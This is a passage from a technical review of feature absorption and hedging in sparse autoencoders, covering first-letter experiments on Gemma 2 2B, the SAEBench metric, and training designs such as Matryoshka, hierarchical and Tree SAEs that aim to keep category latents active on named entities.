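When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 0 then fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 had a decoder direction that combined both features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Nothing else had changed, so this hierarchy must have caused the gap in when feature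 0's latent fired.

### Category latents that fire weakly

In that experiment, every feature had the same strength whenever it was present. A merged latent adds its two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce inputs in which the ratio varies. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent sometimes fired weakly to make up the difference:

| Strength of the parent feature | Strength of the child feature | Activation of the parent's latent | Activation of the child's latent |
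|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. It may be the more common form for real entities, since a model could represent Paris more strongly as a city in a sentence about population than in one about fashion. The city latent would then fire on Paris, but much more weakly than on a city without its own latent. Someone looking only at the strongest latents on the name would probably miss the city latent.

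A weaker link between parent and child also produces partial absorption. In another experiment, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent activated at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. Names often have imperfect links of this kind. For example, "Paris" usually refers to a city, but it can also be a first name.

Absorption doesn't require a penalty on the size of activations. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 features, including one parent-child pair, and that pair showed the same pattern. The SAE was limited to an average of two active latents per input, but the stated frequencies imply an average of about 2.1 active features. It therefore had slightly too few active latents to represent every feature separately, and absorption reduced the number it needed.

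### "Short" and the latent for words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. They gave the model a few examples of words paired with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and then looked for the Gemma Scope latents that best matched the probe.

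In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to stand for "starts with S". As a classifier, it has an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

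The cosine similarity between latent 1085's decoder direction and the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. However, latent 1085 fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words that start with S, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 adds on those words.

They then tested whether the model uses that contribution. Their measure was the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25:

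1. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered the measure by more than 6. The effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.
2. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating what remained no longer had a significant effect.

The second result matters because a latent for "short" presumably carries much more than a first letter, so ablating it could disrupt the answer in other ways. The effect disappeared when the probe's direction was removed, so the model must have been getting the letter from that part of the latent.

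An entity latent may absorb a category latent and still have a low cosine similarity to it. In the simple derivation, the merged latent has a similarity of 0.71 to the category. A real Paris latent probably also carries France, the French language, tourism and much else, so its similarity to "city" could be as low as 0.12 even if it supplies the whole city direction. A similarity of 0.12 would still be unusual for an unrelated latent, because random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about ±0.02.

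### Measuring how often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric:

1. For each letter, find the latent that classifies it best. Add further latents for as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as capital and lowercase "L".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these main latents fires.
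3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a similarity to the probe above 0.025, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

A similarity of 0.025 is barely more than chance, but the researchers use that threshold only to rule out obviously unrelated latents. They rely mainly on the ablation test to identify absorption. They consider the absorption rate an underestimate because it leaves out tokens on which several latents share the absorption and tokens on which a main latent still fires weakly.

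The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then attention has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect. Ablating a category latent at a name would likewise have little effect once the model had moved the category information to another position.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It differed widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. They conclude that adjusting size and L0 can't remove absorption.

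Part of the reason is a trade-off between precision and recall. In dictionaries with a low L0, the latents for letters were precise but missed many words. With a high L0, they fired on more of the right words but also on many wrong ones. Similarly, raising L0 to make a city latent fire on more cities might also make it fire on rivers and surnames.

### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the metric for SAEBench so that it works at every layer and counts partial and shared absorption. They replaced ablation with a calculation. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, latent $i$ contributes $f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})$ of the property to the reconstruction. The absorption score for a token is the share that comes from latents other than the main ones:

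$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})}$$

If the city latent contributed 0.2 at "Paris" and the Paris latent 0.6, the score would be 0.75. A token scores zero if the main latents account for as much of the property as the activation vector contains. The overall score is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

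This version detects cases that the original misses, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the absorbed direction. Also, with the published settings, any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe counts as absorbing. Small accidental overlaps between the probe and many active latents could therefore raise the score, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the main latent is inactive on half of the tokens.

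In Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, absorption got worse as the dictionaries got larger for six of the seven SAE designs, and only slightly worse for the seventh, Matryoshka SAEs. A higher L0 reduced absorption, and every other design did better than the plain ReLU SAE.

Absorption rates can differ greatly between dictionary designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports first-letter absorption rates of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary and 0.05 for a Matryoshka one, each with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40. The BatchTopK dictionary also used an average of three main latents per letter, compared with one for the Matryoshka dictionary.

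The patterns were substantially different in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent properties such as spelling less reliably, which would make the metric harder to interpret. Likewise, a test of absorption for "athlete" only makes sense in a model that reliably represents which people are athletes.

### The gaps at "Lily" and "Sue"

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* has the published example closest to a category latent failing to fire on names. It compares dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents for a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

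In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires consistently on words for girls and women, such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The dictionary with 1,000 latents has a similar general latent, and separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". In the published examples, the general latent no longer fires on those two names.

As the derivation predicts, the gaps appeared when the dictionary grew, at names that had gained their own latents. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name, even though the general latent in the smaller dictionary fires on it.

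The example is limited evidence about entities. "Lily" is a first name that many characters share, so its latent may respond to a word rather than to one individual. The general latent covers pronouns and common nouns as well as names, so it is broader than a latent for a category such as "athlete". The researchers present these gaps as an illustration and don't report how many other names have one. The stories use a small vocabulary in which a few names are extremely common, so even a dictionary of 1,000 latents has room for latents specific to those names.

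### From spelling to cities and athletes

No published study appears to have measured how often a latent for cities, athletes or landmarks in a language model's residual stream fails to fire on particular members of its category. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with India and Asia, and with pigs and mammals, but they test it only on first letters.

There is good reason to expect entity latents to absorb some category latents. The derivation of absorption assumes only a sparsity constraint and a child feature that implies its parent, and "Paris is a city" is as dependable as "short starts with S". Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries also supports this expectation. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries, which is consistent with absorption, although other faults could also lower sensitivity.

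First-letter spelling tests may still be a poor guide to how often entity latents absorb category latents. The tests use single tokens, many of them common words, and a dictionary of 16,000 or 65,000 latents can have a latent for many of those words. Individual people and places are rarer. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds elsewhere, few of them would have a latent in dictionaries of that size, and absorption by entity latents should mostly be a problem in much larger dictionaries.

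But the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet also contains a counterexample, since its landmark latent and its Golden Gate Bridge latent both fire on the bridge's name. The entity latent may still have weakened the category latent. Comparing the landmark latent's activation on the bridge with its activation on a monument that has no latent of its own would help to show whether it did.

Researchers could probably measure absorption directly, using the 7,904 city names in Ferrando and colleagues' set. They could train a probe for "city", find the main city latents, and calculate the SAEBench absorption score for each name. If absorption works as the derivation suggests, the score should be high for cities that have their own latent and low for the rest.

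### Evidence from other hierarchies

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg came closest to such a measurement. They tested how well single latents matched each level of three hierarchies: geography, biological species and the first letters of text. For each category they chose the latent and firing threshold that gave the best F1 score, then checked the result on new examples. Average scores at every level were highest in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. This suggests that broad categories need not disappear as a dictionary grows.

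Because these models produce one vector per text, the results don't show which latents fire at a name. An average F1 score could also hide gaps at a few famous members. The clearest evidence of gaps again comes from spelling. The table shows the share of inputs with each prefix on which the general latent for "a" fired in dictionaries for Google's Gemini embedding model:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
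|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents had specific latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the direction of each included part of the "a" direction. It had no listed latent for "ah", and the general latent still fired on every "ah" input. The general latent therefore failed to fire only where a more specific latent could fire instead, as the derivation predicts.

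In the largest dictionary the gaps almost closed, even though it had specific latents for all four prefixes. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger dictionaries have more absorption, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also let the larger dictionaries use more latents at once, 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When they raised the limit for the small dictionaries to 128, the temporary loss of the "a" latent disappeared. They conclude that too low a limit on active latents may be the main cause.

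An SAE with a fixed limit of $K$ active latents can keep the city latent on at "Paris" without a penalty if fewer than $K$ other latents are active, but if every activation is penalized, keeping it on always adds to the penalty, however large the dictionary is. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also assume that a child feature can be stronger than its parent. A fully absorbing latent would then add too much of the parent's direction, and no other latent could subtract the excess with a negative activation. Their theory therefore predicts that a large enough dictionary with the right $K$ will have latents that fire on the parent and on each child. Whether features in a language model's residual stream meet these conditions is an open question.

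Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied categories of ordinary nouns in Pythia 160M, such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear. But they use "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which the members lose their separate latents and one shared direction represents the whole family. They measure how closely the dictionary's directions match the family and its members, rather than whether a category latent fires on each member. Their theory favours the shared direction only if the cost of an active latent is at least

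$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of members present at once and $\alpha$ is the strength of what distinguishes each one. With a single member, as at the name of one city, no cost is high enough. The study therefore can't fill the gap in the evidence about names.

### What to check when a category latent is silent

The model may still represent Paris as a city even if the city latent doesn't fire on "Paris". To test this, researchers can train a linear probe to separate cities from other subjects, using activation vectors from the same layer and token position, and then apply it to names they left out of the training, including "Paris". If the probe identifies Paris as a city, the information is present in the activation vector.

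The next step is to find out which latents supply it. For each active latent, the share of the category that it contributes is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})}{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{p}}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's direction. The main possibilities are:

| Does the probe find "city"? | Largest shares | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The Paris latent | Absorption |
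| Yes | Latents for narrower kinds of city | Splitting |
| Yes | None of any size | The SAE failed to reconstruct the category |
| No | Not applicable | The model may not represent the category at this token |

Comparing decoder directions without the activations is quicker but less reliable, because it ignores how strongly each latent fires. Latent 1085, for example, would look unimportant from its similarity of 0.12. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial examples, the parent latent's encoder pointed away from the absorbed child while its decoder did not. They suggest that this mismatch could also help to detect absorption, but note that it may have other causes.

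The directions of entity latents can suggest absorption even without a probe. In the simple derivation, merged latents for Paris and Tokyo would have a similarity of 0.5, because each includes the city direction. In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's study, the median similarity among latents for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one of about 131,000. High similarity is only a hint, because a model may also represent the identities of related cities in similar directions.

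A latent can also be silent because of the SAE's activation rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, use the term "rank interference" for cases where a TopK latent matches the input but is switched off because other latents score higher. A JumpReLU latent can also fall just short of its threshold. Researchers can check for both by looking at the latent's score before the SAE applies its rule. A clearly positive score on "Paris" suggests that the rule switched off the city latent, whereas full absorption in the simple derivation gives a score of zero.

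The two ablations on "short" provide a stronger test than a probe. To run the same test on Paris, researchers would ask the model what kind of place Paris is, ablate the Paris latent, and then repeat the ablation after removing the city direction from that latent. If only the first ablation damages the answer, the model was using the category information that the Paris latent had absorbed. Ablating the city latent would have no effect, because its activation at the name is already zero.

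## Training methods that keep category latents active on entities

An ordinary SAE does best when its Chicago latent carries the "city" direction and its city latent doesn't fire on the name, because one active latent then does the work of two. For both to fire, a training method has to remove that advantage. Researchers have tried to do so by:

- making the general latents reconstruct the activation vector without help from the specific ones
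- building the hierarchy into the dictionary, so that a specific latent can fire only when its general latent does
- penalising latents whose directions are similar.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. Each dictionary consists of the first $m$ latents and has to reconstruct the vector alone. Apart from a term that keeps latents from going dead, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the loss as

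$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes. For Gemma 2 2B, these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the city latent is among the first 2,048 and the Chicago latent comes later. If the vector at "Chicago" is again $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}$ (the city direction plus whatever distinguishes Chicago), the squared errors are:

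| City latent | Chicago latent adds | Error with early latents only | Error with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at 1 | $\mathbf{e}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Silent | $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}$ | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the last column, where the two options tie, so the pressure for sparsity keeps the city latent silent. In a Matryoshka SAE, a silent city latent adds 1 to the loss at every level that has the city latent but not the Chicago latent, which is four levels if the Chicago latent is in the last of the five groups.

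If the category latent and the entity latent are in the same group, every nested reconstruction includes both or neither, so the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption. This could be a problem for narrow categories such as lighthouses, whose category latent may be useful too rarely to be placed in an early group.

Some absorption can also survive if the SAE penalises the size of activations. Suppose the city latent fires at $1 - \delta$ on "Chicago" and the Chicago latent supplies the rest. With one inner level and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ at both levels, the cost at the name, ignoring the lengths of the directions, is

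$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda\,(3 - 2\delta)$$

This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the city latent would fire at 0.9, whereas in an ordinary SAE it would fall to 0.

The closest published evidence to a before-and-after comparison on names comes from the small model trained on children's stories. In ordinary dictionaries, the general latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue" once those names had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still fired on both.

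The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% longer | Baseline |

The researchers expected slightly worse reconstruction, since absorption is one way an ordinary SAE reduces the number of active latents. At higher L0, reconstructions from either type of SAE worsened the language model's predictions about equally. Matryoshka SAEs with three levels preserved the model's predictions better than those with five but allowed more absorption. Using ten levels instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made the latents harder to interpret. On models trained to play chess and Othello, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage.

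*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that Matryoshka training reduces "hard" absorption, in which the general latent doesn't fire at all, but leaves a "soft" form, in which both latents fire but the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger. The calculation above suggests a possible reason. If Chicago's identity has strength $s$, the city latent's activation is $1 - \delta s$, which falls as $s$ rises. So even when the city latent fires on "Chicago", its activation may be too low to reflect how strongly the model represents Chicago as a city.

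### Hedging in the smallest dictionaries

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, which are prone to feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent mixes in some of the other. This happens because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower average error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

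For a city latent with no Chicago latent beside it, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let $p_{\text{Chicago}}$ be the share of inputs that are Chicago, and $p_{\text{other}}$ the share that are cities with no identity of their own. The single direction with the lowest squared error lies at an angle $\theta$ from $\mathbf{c}$ towards $\mathbf{e}$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{\text{Chicago}}}{p_{\text{other}}}$$

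With shares of 5% and 20%, the direction contains 0.24 times as much of $\mathbf{e}$ as of $\mathbf{c}$. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with those frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. A hedged city latent should therefore lean towards the cities mentioned most often and hardly at all towards obscure ones.

Absorption and hedging have opposite effects on the name:

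| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| City latent on "Chicago" | Fires too weakly or not at all | Fires too strongly |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reduce error |
| When it happens | Chicago has its own latent | Chicago has no latent |
| Gets worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Relationship needed | One feature implies the other | Any correlation |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose some of what the new latents now represent. They compared this change with the change expected for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, every dictionary from 128 to about 65,000 latents showed some hedging, and it was far worse at 4,096 latents and below. The smallest Matryoshka level in the Gemma test above has 2,048 latents,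 which puts it in the range where hedging was far worse.

Zhang and colleagues raise a related doubt about the argument that the first Matryoshka latent will represent a category cleanly. In their model of a family with $K$ members, the average activation vector is proportional to

$$K\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{r}_i$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the family's shared direction, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is what distinguishes member $i$, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The average thus includes every member's identity, so the first latent matches $\mathbf{v}$ only under further assumptions. The mismatch may be small for large families. If the directions are perpendicular and $\alpha = 1$, the average of a ten-member family has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to $\mathbf{v}$.

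Chanin and colleagues give the inner levels less weight in the loss, so that hedging and absorption roughly cancel out. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost had about a third of the outermost's weight. The resulting SAE did better than a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on tests of probing, splitting and isolating concepts, and absorption stayed low.

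The right balance is uncertain. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a version with less weight on the inner levels had more absorption than one with equal weights. Chanin and colleagues show that a single set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

### Sub-latents and the "Chicago" example

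Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of general latents, each with a small SAE of its own. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} \Big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{U}_j\, S_j(\mathbf{P}_j\,\mathbf{x}) \Big)$$

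where $z_j$ is the activation of top-level latent $j$. The matrix $\mathbf{P}_j$ reduces the activation vector to a few dimensions, the small autoencoder $S_j$ picks one sub-latent, and $\mathbf{U}_j$ converts the result back to full size. A sub-latent can contribute only when its top-level latent is among the $K$ active ones.

This removes much of the reward for absorption. Once the city latent is active, its sub-latent doesn't use up another of the $K$ places, so merging "city" with "Chicago" saves little. The loss also includes a term, with a weight of 0.1, for how well the top level alone reconstructs the vector. But the top level is an ordinary TopK SAE, so it can still learn a separate Chicago latent that absorbs "city".

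Muchane and colleagues illustrate the design with the word "Chicago". For this example, they trained the SAE on Gemma 2 2B's unembeddings, which are the fixed vectors the model uses to score each token as a possible next word. It had 2,048 top-level latents with 32 sub-latents each. Five top-level latents were active:

| Top-level latent | Its activation | Selected sub-latent | Sub-latent's activation |
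|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, such as Toronto, Chicago and Denver | 0.41 | Madrid, Barcelona and Tucson | Near zero |
| "American" | 0.13 | "USA" | Near zero |
| US states, such as Texas and Alabama | 0.12 | Midwestern states, such as Iowa and Kansas | Much higher |
| "Chrom" and "Chrome" | 0.11 | Chromosomes and browsers | Near zero |
| The letters "il" | 0.09 | Longer fragments, such as "ilo" | Near zero |

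The city latent fires on "Chicago", as intended. Each small SAE has to select one sub-latent even if none fits, which explains the odd selection of the one for Madrid and Barcelona. That sub-latent's activation is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction. The sub-latent for Midwestern states is active and makes sense, because Chicago is in Illinois. The top-level latents for "Chrom" and "il" appear to reflect spelling.

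None of these sub-latents picks out Chicago itself. Muchane and colleagues also trained three variants that left out one or both of the extra penalties in their loss. In all three, the sub-latent selected under "cities" had Chicago and Boston among its top words. The researchers saw no obvious advantage from either penalty, and one word isn't enough to show that the penalties prevent a Chicago sub-latent.

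Unembeddings also have no context, so the example can't show which latents would fire on "Chicago" in a sentence. Muchane and colleagues trained their main SAEs on a billion activation vectors, collected from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text. One top-level latent in these SAEs responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a sub-latent for Stanford. First-letter absorption was lower than in a TopK SAE and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

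The hierarchical SAE was also more consistent across languages. The researchers compared the eight strongest latents at the end of an English passage with the eight strongest at the end of its French translation. For the hierarchical SAE, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

### A tree that forms during training

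Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange all the latents in one tree, with two or four layers in their experiments. Each latent below the first layer has a parent in some earlier layer or is attached directly to the root, in which case it can fire freely. Otherwise, a gate applies:

$$f_i^{*}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if the parent's activation is above zero} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

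If the Chicago latent's parent is the city latent, turning off the city latent also turns off the Chicago latent. The SAE then loses both directions, so training no longer favors keeping the city latent off. However, the gate opens at any positive activation, so the city latent could fire very weakly and leave most of the reconstruction to the Chicago latent. To discourage this, Cao and colleagues add a nested loss like a Matryoshka SAE's, in which each layer, together with the layers before it, must reconstruct the vector.

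At intervals during training, an automatic procedure finds latents that have been inactive for more than ten million tokens and moves them to parents that account for a large share of the reconstruction error. A latent has to fire at least once in 50,000 tokens to be a parent. A latent for a rarely mentioned city therefore couldn't be the parent of latents for the city's landmarks.

Cao and colleagues compared their Tree SAE with other designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar first-letter absorption, well below that of a TopK SAE. With about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE, but with about 49,000 they were roughly equal, so the gate adds little protection against absorption in larger dictionaries, at least on this test.

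The clearer gain is in finding real parent–child pairs. Earlier methods mostly looked for a general latent that fires whenever a specific one does, but unrelated latents can also fit this pattern. For example, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

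Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect the specific concept, take its direction $\mathbf{p}$, and calculate

$$\min(\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{child}},\ \mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}})$$

The score is high only if both latents help reconstruct the concept. The main test used 100 parents sampled from each SAE and counted a pair as valid if both latents' directions were among the five closest to the probe. The Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

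The same condition would help check whether a city latent that fires on "Chicago" contributes the "city" direction there, because firing alone doesn't show that. Some pairs in the Tree SAE still fail the condition, and its rigid structure leaves more latents dead than other designs do. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate might help.

### A penalty on similar directions

OrtSAE, which Korznikov and others proposed in 2025, keeps the usual flat dictionary. As Levinson explains, it penalises high cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, comparing them in groups to save computation. A Chicago latent that has absorbed "city" points partly in the city latent's direction. If the penalty pushes the two directions apart, the Chicago latent can no longer supply the city direction, so the city latent has to fire.

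This remedy is indirect, because a latent can absorb a category without being very similar to it, as the latent for "short" did. A penalty on high similarity might do little in such a case. It could also push apart entities that the model represents similarly.

*C²R* criticises OrtSAE for applying the same penalty regardless of how strongly the latents fire, which could damage latents for rare features. The *C²R* penalty takes into account both activations and similarity, and adding it to OrtSAE gave further improvements. Levinson's penalty has a related aim, but targets latents that decompose easily rather than similar pairs.

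### Entities with more than one category

Chicago is a city, a port and a place in Illinois. A Tree SAE gives the Chicago latent only one parent, so the gate can keep only one of these category latents active, and the others depend on the nested loss. Cao and colleagues' test of valid pairs is similarly limited, because it covers only the five latents closest to the probe. One of these must be the Chicago latent, so at most four can be category latents.

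A hierarchical SAE handles this better because several top-level latents can be active on one name. The latents for cities and US states were both active on "Chicago", for example. However, the dictionary's information about Chicago may be spread over sub-latents in different parts of the hierarchy, with no single latent for the entity.

Matryoshka SAEs order latents but don't assign them parents, so one entity latent can sit below any number of categories. Some evidence suggests that this flexibility matters. When the Matryoshka researchers traced latents through ordinary dictionaries of increasing size, many specific latents matched more than one general latent. They drew the result as a tree only to make it easier to read.

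*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* suggests a compromise: fix the structure for the broadest concepts and allow more flexibility below them. It also questions whether keeping the list of active latents short should be the priority, since a longer list with consistent categories could be more useful.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the missing test on names

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The team used a version of the Matryoshka loss, a nested training method that earlier work had found to reduce absorption (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind, 2025). The original Gemma Scope, in which Ferrando and colleagues found their known-entity latents, did not use this loss.

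McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, checked one expected effect of the nested loss and found that early latents fire much more often than later ones, though not in strict order of frequency. This is consistent with general latents coming first, but a latent can fire often without representing a category. The paper reports no test of absorption, and it lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with splitting.

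Most of the evidence for these designs comes from spelling, because the Matryoshka, hierarchical and Tree SAE studies all measure absorption using the first letters of words. Matryoshka SAEs also separated concepts well in other tests, such as removing gender from a classifier of professions, but those tests use whole passages of text and don't measure which latents fire at a name. The only published comparison of how often category latents fire on named entities with and without nested training appears to be for female names in children's stories.

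Researchers could run the city-name test suggested earlier on the Matryoshka study's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and on the ordinary SAEs from the same study. These are better suited to the comparison than the two Gemma Scope releases because the study's researchers trained both kinds on the same data in the same order. The Gemma Scope releases cover different language models, so comparing them wouldn't settle the question.

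If nested training works on names as it does on spelling, the city latent should fire about as strongly on cities that have their own latent as on cities that don't. Hedging would make the city latent fire unusually strongly on the most frequently mentioned cities. Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries of about a million latents probably have latents for more cities, but a fair test with them would need an ordinary SAE of the same size trained on the same Gemma 3 activations.
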